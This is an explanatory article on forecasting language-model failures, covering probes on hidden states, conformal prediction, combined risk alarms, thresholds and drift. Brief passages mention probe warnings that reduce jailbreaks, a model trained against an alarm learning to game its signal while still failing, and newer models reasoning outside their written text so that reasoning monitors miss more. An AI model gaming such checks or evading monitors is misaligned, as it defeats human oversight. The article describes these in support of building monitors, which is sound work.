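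Five samples also take five times the computation of one, which drains a phone's battery faster. Token probabilities, where available, can reduce this computation. In a test on graduate-level science questions, Thoria and colleagues ranked questions by the token probabilities of a single answer and skipped repeated sampling (15 answers per question) for the most confident ones. With Gemma, they could skip 30% of the questions without missing any of the 20 on which the majority answer was wrong. With Qwen3.5-9B, they could safely skip only 20%. Token probabilities were still a poor substitute for repeated answers, with a PR-AUC of about 0.42 compared with 0.78 for agreement among the answers.

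### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement among sampled answers can only reveal errors that vary between samples. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, which produces a semantic entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. These repeated errors get the same score as right answers on which all the samples agree. If the samples agree on 90% of the right answers, a measure that counts answers has an AUROC of 0.45 for detecting repeated errors, slightly worse than guessing.

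*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats, using four models and two sets of questions. It called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. In tests on Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A consistency check may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors.

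Taking more samples from the same model doesn't help detect self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples, but using a different model might. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a classifier on each model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. When the second model was much larger than the first and from the same family, the best weight for the first model's score was zero, which amounts to using a more knowledgeable model to judge the answer.

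Thoria and colleagues suggest that committed failures are errors of this kind, but their results don't clearly fit that explanation. They had classified Gemma's failures on those questions as committed, yet agreement was by far the better predictor for Gemma too.

### How to train a probe

A classifier that reads hidden states can sometimes detect an error that the model would repeat, because it learns from examples of wrong answers instead of looking for doubt. Training a probe takes five steps:

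1. Run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand tasks.
2. Save its hidden state at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the prompt.
3. Label each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a weight for every number in the hidden state.
5. Choose the layer on some held-out tasks and test the result on others.

If h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is a constant, a linear probe computes

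P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)))

The model calculates the hidden state anyway, so probing it adds almost no computation to a run. Before the model writes anything, a probe on the last token of the prompt can predict whether it will fail.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe could predict from the hidden state at the last prompt token whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass the tests. On 444 tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. However, a probe that only recognised hard tasks could also score well.

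*LLMs Encode Their Failures* used linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states to predict whether the majority of five answers would be right. At high reasoning effort, which makes forecasts harder, the probes had an AUROC of 0.64. A small neural network reading the same hidden states reached 0.76, so the states still contained some information that a linear probe could not pick up. But for predicting the exact success rate, the neural network lost more accuracy at high effort than the linear probe did.

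### Conformal prediction

A developer who wants to act on a probe's forecast needs to know when to trust it. *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate. For a probe that predicts whether a model will answer or refuse, it works as follows:

1. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the probe assigned to what the model actually did.
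3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and let q be the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new prompt, keep every outcome whose score would be at most q.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.7, the probe keeps every outcome it gives a probability of at least 0.3. If it gives "answer" a probability of 95%, it keeps only that outcome. At 60%, it keeps both outcomes, so the result is inconclusive. The outcomes it keeps will include the true one at least 90% of the time, as long as the new prompts come from the same mix as the examples.

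This guarantee is an average over all prompts, including those for which the probe can't rule out either outcome. If the probe keeps both outcomes for 60 of 100 prompts, it can't be wrong about those, so all ten permitted errors may fall among the other 40. In that case, only 75% of its definite predictions would be right.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used this idea to build early warnings from the last token of the prompt. Their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B mostly used a simpler rule, which takes the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's qualifying predictions on the validation examples are right. Suppose that, of 1,000 validation examples, 600 get a prediction with at least 70% confidence, and 510 of those predictions (85%) are right. At 80% confidence or more, there are 400 predictions, and 364 (91%) are right.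 The rule would choose 80% over 70%, leaving the other 600 examples without a prediction. This procedure is sensible, but the conformal guarantee does not cover it, because the chosen threshold may have met the 90% target on the validation examples partly by luck.

The probes predicted some kinds of behaviour well. They made confident predictions about refusals for 83% of prompts in a set of harmful and harmless requests, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. For questions with no answer, they made confident predictions for 15% of one set and 44% of another, with similar accuracy. Predicting whether the output would break a required data format was harder. The probe made no confident predictions for one of three sets, and its accuracy was as low as 84%, below the 90% target. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* adds that a warning system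 built on the probes reduced successful *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules, by 91%.

The probes could also predict which option a model would choose after writing out its reasoning. Skipping the reasoning whenever the probe was confident reduced computation by an average of 65% on 27 sets of classification tasks and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. But when Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the chosen option would be *wrong*, the results were close to chance. They suspect that a probe can't detect an error if the model doesn't contain the knowledge needed to identify it. The programming probe may have done better because the difficulty of a programming task is easier to detect than a gap in factual knowledge. Good forecasts of refusals or broken formats are not evidence that a probe can forecast wrong answers.

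### Whether correctness probes transfer to new tasks

A probe has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to test how well they do this. Their score is 1 for the best possible ranking of a model's outputs, 0 for a random ranking, and negative for anything worse than random. The results below are for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The simple baseline is the probability of the whole answer, which needs no training.

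| Predictor | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on several other datasets, some with the same kind of task | Trained on several datasets with a different kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The best probe beat the baseline on familiar data but did worse than it on all other data. The choice of layer made only a modest difference on familiar data, so a developer who tested only on that data might well choose the last layer and get a probe that is worse than guessing on a new task. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer also transferred better than using only the last token's. For long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, but the baseline was no better than chance either. Some of these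 losses depend on the scoring method, since the probe held up better on new data when a language model judged the answers.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained probes to predict whether programs in one language were correct, then tested them on different problems in another language. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for programs by Qwen3-Coder-30B, and from 0.86 to 0.69 for those by GPT-OSS-20B. They also asked each model whether the program was correct and recorded the probability of "Yes". In the original language, this probability had a lower AUROC than the probe, at 0.76 for Qwen and 0.70 for GPT-OSS, but its AUROC hardly changed with the language. In the new language, the probe was not significantly better for either model.

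Campos and colleagues sampled ten programs per problem, so they could also compare good and bad attempts at the same problem. In a new language, every method they tested had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 on this comparison. Most of what transferred was the ability to recognise hard problems, which does not help a developer choose among ten programs for the same problem.

Researchers had more success predicting whether a model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. They searched for six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict, meaning that copying the values along them from one run into another makes the second run give the first run's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, the score of a probe on these six values fell from 0.76 to 0.73 in a new language, while an ordinary probe's score fell by 0.09. The advantage did not appear in GPT-OSS, and no method reliably predicted whether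 verdicts were right when the benchmark changed from programming puzzles to practical tasks.

Other tests in 2026 had mixed results, which depended mostly on how different the new data were from the training data. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found probes fairly robust between two programming benchmarks, although training on the target benchmark worked best. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes transferred reasonably well between datasets in the same field, especially mathematics, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) used individual neurons as the signal and measured an average AUROC of 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across six fields. Results also varied by model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe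 kept 81% of its advantage over a trivial guess when it moved to other question sets, while the probes for Gemma and Qwen kept none.

One explanation is that different kinds of error produce different patterns in the hidden states. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares the average hidden state of wrong answers with that of right ones. The direction of this difference was similar in different parts of one dataset but almost unrelated between datasets. Stacey and colleagues also found that new probes worked well when trained on the new data. The hidden states still contain information about correctness, but along a different direction from the one the old probe's weights measure.

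A monitor can allow for this by giving the probe less weight on unfamiliar input. Stacey and colleagues measured each example's Mahalanobis distance from the probe's training data and shifted weight from the probe to the probability of the whole answer as the distance grew. For Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 to 0.61 on unfamiliar data, and was never worse than the baseline. It did not help with long answers, where the baseline had no signal.

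A probe's performance drops more when the model is replaced than when the task changes. *CHORD* (2026) moved three kinds of trained detector between Llama, Qwen and Ministral models of about the same size, with hidden states of the same length. All three worked well on the model they were trained on but were nearly random on the others. A developer who switches models therefore has to label new outputs and train the detector again. Ashok and May usually needed fewer than a thousand examples for this, though theirs were easy to label automatically. Checking a thousand factual answers takes much more work.

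## Building an alarm and checking that it works

Context length, stated confidence, internal states and disagreement among repeated answers can all help predict failure, but none of them works well on every kind of task. A developer can combine several signals into one estimate of risk and have software raise an alarm when the estimate is high. Fitting the combination is easy, but checking whether the alarm is right often enough to be worth acting on takes more work.

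### Recording conditions and labelling outcomes

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions from its policy documents. For every answer, its software could record the model version, the type of question, the number of tokens in the context, whether the retrieved documents contradict each other, and how many of five extra answers to the same question disagree with the one it sends. The software should record only information available when it checks whether to raise the alarm.

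Someone then has to label a sample of answers as right or wrong. If 3% are wrong, 1,000 randomly chosen answers contain about 30 failures. A common rule of thumb is to have ten failures per signal, which would allow just three signals.

Labelling more of the suspicious answers produces more failures for the same work, but it also makes failures look more common than they are. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends correcting for this with weights. For example, the company might regard 2,000 of 10,000 answers as suspicious. It labels 500 of these and finds 50 failures, then labels 500 of the other 8,000 and finds 5. Each labelled answer stands for 4 answers in the first group and 16 in the second, so the estimated number of failures is

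50 × 4 + 5 × 16 = 280, or 2.8% of all answers.

Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 5.5%. The company also has to keep labelling some answers that the alarm doesn't flag, because reviewers who check only flagged answers won't find the failures it misses.

### Fitting a simple model

Logistic regression is a good first choice for combining the signals. It works like a linear probe, but its inputs are the recorded conditions instead of a model's internal activations. Suppose the formula that best fits the company's labelled answers is

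risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = −4 + 1.5 × (1 if the documents conflict, otherwise 0) + 3 × (share of extra answers that disagree)

| Documents conflict | Extra answers that disagree | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 of 5 | 1.8% |
| No | 2 of 5 | 5.7% |
| Yes | 0 of 5 | 7.6% |
| Yes | 2 of 5 | 21% |

A conflict multiplies the odds of failure by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The corrected SPAR-H formula for human error also multiplies odds, but its multipliers come from a manual, while the company gets its multipliers from recorded outcomes.

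More complicated methods do not necessarily work better. Pacchiardi and colleagues got more accurate probabilities from logistic regression than from XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They used XGBoost's default settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Combining weak signals can help a lot. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* tried to rank 5,230 agent tasks from 17 benchmarks by difficulty before any agent attempted them. The rank correlation with actual difficulty (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one) was 0.09 using the length of the task description, 0.19 using entropy features, and 0.40 using all the features together. The combined ranking is still rough, but it used about 25 times fewer tokens than running every task ten times would have.

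### Testing against simpler predictors

The combined model should predict failure better than any of its signals alone, and better than the language model's failure rate in its other attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the second comparison on 6,727 runs by 17 language models. One predictor used only that failure rate, another used only the current run, and a third used both.

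| Information used | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Other attempts at the task | 0.894 | 0.103 |
| Current run | 0.726 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 |

Adding the whole current run to the task's record barely improved the ranking and left the Brier score unchanged. A company with recurring tasks should therefore start with a table of failure rates by task, which may predict failures almost as well as a much more complex monitor.

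A new task has no record, so the comparison needs a different baseline. On the same runs, the subject area and difficulty tier that the benchmark's designers assigned to each task gave an AUROC of 0.826. Predictors that used only the text of a programming problem and the name of the project did much worse on two other sets of runs, at 0.60 and 0.62. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses a control that is easy to copy. It has Claude Opus 4.7 rate the difficulty of every task from 1 to 10, then checks whether other models' ratings of themselves still improve the prediction.

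How the developer splits the data matters as much as the baseline. All attempts at a task belong on the same side of the split, or the predictor can score well by recognising tasks it has already seen. Fitting the predictor on data from January to March and testing it on April's imitates real use better. Leaving out one whole kind of task shows what happens when users bring something new. When *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* left out whole benchmarks, the rank correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.23.

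The number of test cases can also be misleading. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations may hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If n answers come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 answers from each of 100 customers and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 answers are worth about 417 independent ones.

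### Predictors trained on past results

A predictor can also work from the question alone, which lets software turn a question away before the model spends any time on it. Researchers call such a predictor an *assessor*. *PredictaBoard*, the benchmark of Pacchiardi and colleagues, tests assessors in four steps:

1. Take a record of which questions a model got right and wrong. The main set is MMLU-Pro, with 11,383 difficult multiple-choice questions.
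2. Convert the text of each question into a list of numbers, known as an embedding.
3. Train a classifier on part of the record to predict success from these numbers.
4. Rank the remaining questions by predicted success, and accept as many as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a limit.

The share of questions accepted in the last step is the combined score of the model and its assessor. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right. If its assessor rejects 100 questions, 70 of which the model would have got wrong, then 180 of the remaining 900 answers, or 20%, are wrong. The pair therefore scores 90% at a 20% error limit. To get the error rate below 5%, the assessor might have to accept only 200 questions, for a score of 20%.

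Scoring a model together with its alarm can favour a less accurate model. In one of Pacchiardi and colleagues' illustrations, a system that is right 50% of the time scores higher than one that is right 66% of the time. The less accurate system's failures are much easier to predict, so users can accept more of its work under a strict limit on errors.

Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 models with 12 assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. Most assessors performed close to chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of the questions at the 20% limit, but mainly because the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply at 10% and 5%, and was almost zero at stricter limits. The best pair at one limit was often not the best at another.

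The assessors did worse still on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning questions that they were not trained on. These assessors were deliberately simple and read only the question, although *PredictaBoard* also allows assessors to read the model's internal activations before it answers. Their results are therefore a weak baseline for newer methods.

### Predicting from the demands of a task

An embedding mostly captures what a question is about, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead describe each question by what it requires. GPT-4o rates it from 0 to 5 on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and identifying relevant information. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. Five people rated a sample of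 questions using the same instructions, and their agreed ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

The researchers then ran 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with one that used embeddings and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the question. When they averaged the AUROCs, they gave more weight to the more accurate models.

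| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the random forest using rated demands and the Llama model performed about equally well, but the random forest trained in 4 seconds while the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. Rated demands had the advantage on new benchmarks, where embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The probabilities based on rated demands also remained well calibrated on new benchmarks, with an expected calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the Llama model.

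Even so, the reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. If they are right, predicting current models' failures with the same ratings would require harder questions and probably a longer scale.

For coding agents, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each task and separate abilities for the model and its *scaffold*, the software that lets the model use tools. The two abilities simply add up:

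P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)))

A developer who changes the model can therefore keep the other two estimates and measure only the new model's ability on a small number of tasks. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, this method predicted success on new tasks with an AUROC of 0.841, or 0.786 when it used only the problem statement. The second figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because the first also relied on information such as the official solution and its tests, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. Pooling strong and weak agents probably also raised both figures somewhat.

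### How predictable agents are

All these predictors give one forecast per task, so they can't do well if an agent succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by running 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. If an agent solves a task with probability p, its consistency is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always or never solves the task, 0.64 if it solves it 90% of the time, and 0 if it solves it half the time. The best possible forecast for a single attempt is p, the probability that the agent solves the task. The expected Brier score of that forecast is p × (1 − p), which equals (1 − consistency) / 4. If an agent's average consistency is 0.6, no forecast based on the task alone can have an expected Brier score below 0.10.

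Consistency was low for all 15 models, even with the temperature set to 0 wherever the service allowed it. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. The agents handled simulated tool failures well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in the wording of a task. A test set should therefore include reworded versions of the same request.

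Overall reliability improved only a little across the models, which came out between early 2024 and mid-2026, while accuracy rose much faster. The gains in calibration were clearest in the Claude models. Newer agents' confidence also became better at separating successes from failures on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier. They used only 26 of its tasks, so small differences between models there mean little.

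### False alarms when failures are rare

An alarm's usefulness depends on how common failures are. Suppose an alarm flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones (an AUROC of 0.75). The table shows the results for 10,000 answers at two failure rates.

| | 3% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 3,000 |
| True alarms | 210 | 2,100 |
| False alarms | 1,940 | 1,400 |
| Precision | 9.8% | 60% |

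The alarm is equally good at telling right from wrong in both columns. At the lower base rate there are simply so many right answers that a fifth of them far outnumber the errors. If b is the base rate, s the share of failures that the alarm catches and f the share of successes that it flags, then

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The same calculation is simpler with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by s/f, which is 3.5 here. If there are 3 wrong answers for every 97 right ones overall, there are 10.5 wrong answers for every 97 right ones among those flagged. For half of all alarms to be real at this base rate, the alarm would have to flag only 2.2% of right answers while still catching 70% of wrong ones.

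A precision of 10% can still be useful. Reviewers who check only the flagged answers read about a fifth of the total and see 70% of the errors, so they find more than three times as many errors per answer read as they would by checking at random. But the 7,850 unflagged answers still include 90 wrong ones.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Most alarms turn a risk score into a yes or no, and the best cutoff depends on what each mistake costs. Let R be the cost of a review, M the cost of a wrong answer that gets through, and r the share of wrong answers that a reviewer notices. A review is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds its cost, which means that the risk p has to satisfy

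p > R / (r × M)

If a review costs $2, a wrong answer costs $50 and reviewers notice 80% of errors, the threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 50), or 5%. If a wrong answer costs $20, the threshold rises to 12.5%. The next table applies these costs to the 10,000 answers with a 3% base rate.

| Policy | Errors that get through | Total cost at $50 per error | Total cost at $20 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 300 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
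| Review flagged answers | 132 | $10,900 | $6,940 |
| Review everything | 60 | $23,000 | $21,200 |

The same alarm saves $4,100 in the first case and loses $940 in the second, because its precision of 9.8% is above the first threshold and below the second.

The formula requires calibrated probabilities. If the scores rank the answers correctly but aren't calibrated, the company can try several cutoffs on labelled data, choose the one that costs least, and confirm that choice on separate labelled data. If reviewers can check only 500 answers a day, the practical rule is to give them the 500 with the highest risk.

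A false alarm does more harm when it stops an agent than when it triggers a review, because stopping throws away a run that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs with a fixed token budget and simulated monitors of different quality. Stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run.

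Two systems show that an alarm's usefulness depends on what happens after a warning as well as on how well the alarm predicts failure. The first, trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, restarted unpromising runs instead of abandoning them. It saved 15% to 20% of tokens with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The second predicted failure well on recorded runs but lowered the success rate in use, because its interventions disrupted runs that were going well. Developers should therefore test the alarm and the response together on live tasks.

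### Two thresholds to stop flickering

A monitor that updates its risk estimate during a run also needs separate thresholds for switching the alarm on and off, so that small changes in the estimate don't switch it repeatedly. Suppose the estimated risk goes through the values 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.39. With a single threshold of 0.50, the alarm switches on or off six times. If it switches on above 0.50 but off only below 0.40, it comes on at the second value and stays on until the last. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and household thermostats use it too.

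Marwah and colleagues used these two thresholds for their Fatigue Index. With a single threshold, the alarm switched 19 to 21 times per answer, or about once every six tokens in answers of up to 120 tokens. With two, it switched 1.4 to 1.7 times.

A steadier alarm is not necessarily more accurate. An alarm that came on at the start of every answer and stayed on would switch only once, and the Fatigue Index is above its threshold most of the time. Hysteresis also makes the alarm turn off later, so a developer should choose the lower threshold by checking how often runs fail after their risk has dropped back to that level.

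### How an alarm gets worse over time

An alarm that passed every test can stop working when the model changes. The new version may fail for different reasons, and detectors trained on one model's internal states can become almost useless on another. Even if the alarm catches the same share of failures and flags the same share of successes, its precision falls when the model fails less often. An alarm that catches 70% of failures and flags 20% of successes has a precision of 28% when 10% of answers are wrong, but only 9.8% when 3% are. Before switching models, the company can run both versions on a set of labelled questions and refit the alarm's weights and threshold.

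New users can have the same effect without any change to the model. Zhao borrows the idea of an *operational profile* from software engineering, which is a list of the tasks that a user brings and how often each occurs. The user's failure rate is then

failure rate = Σ (share of tasks of type x) × (failure rate on type x)

Suppose a model fails on 1% of simple look-ups and 20% of calculations. A customer whose requests are 95% look-ups and 5% calculations sees about 2% of answers fail, while one who asks for equal numbers of both sees 10.5% fail. Users can also disagree about what counts as a failure, such as whether an email has the right tone.

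Zhao supports the argument with an old study of IBM software, in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many failures as fixing 100 of these rare ones. Similarly, a test set full of unusual, hard questions is good for discovering weaknesses but can't show how often a particular user will run into them. Zhao's paper sets out a research agenda and has no new data from deployed models, so it doesn't show how large these differences are in practice.

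It is hard to build and check an alarm for rare but severe failures because there are so few examples. If an alarm has caught all five of the severe failures on record, its true catch rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that such failures happen less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 independent runs without one. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard limit instead of including it in their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Requiring a person to approve every refund above a certain sum would prevent the worst of these errors without having to predict them.

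The way people respond to the alarm can also change. When nine out of ten alarms are false, reviewers may start to approve flagged answers after a quick glance. If the share of errors they notice falls from 80% to 40%, the total cost at $50 per error rises from $10,900 to $15,100, slightly more than the cost with no alarm. A manager can measure that share by slipping answers with known errors into the queue. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that people will treat whatever passes the check as safe.

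Finally, an alarm can become less useful if developers train the model to avoid setting it off. A model rewarded for a low Fatigue Index could keep its entropy in the range that scores well while making as many mistakes as before, and the alarm would miss them. Marwah and colleagues warn about this, as do Rabanser and colleagues for their own measures. The safest course is to keep the alarm's signals out of training and reward correct outcomes instead. A rising failure rate among unflagged answers would suggest that the signal has stopped working.

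### Monitors in production

How good an alarm has to be depends on what happens when it misses a failure. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable in a service that issues refunds without supervision.

AI companies also run monitors for a harder problem, detecting when a model is doing something it should not. Many of these monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic also wants monitors that read internal activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.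 A monitor that reads only text could therefore miss more with each new model.

Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Most companies that use a language model can't access its activations, so they have even more reason to keep other safeguards in case an alarm fails.
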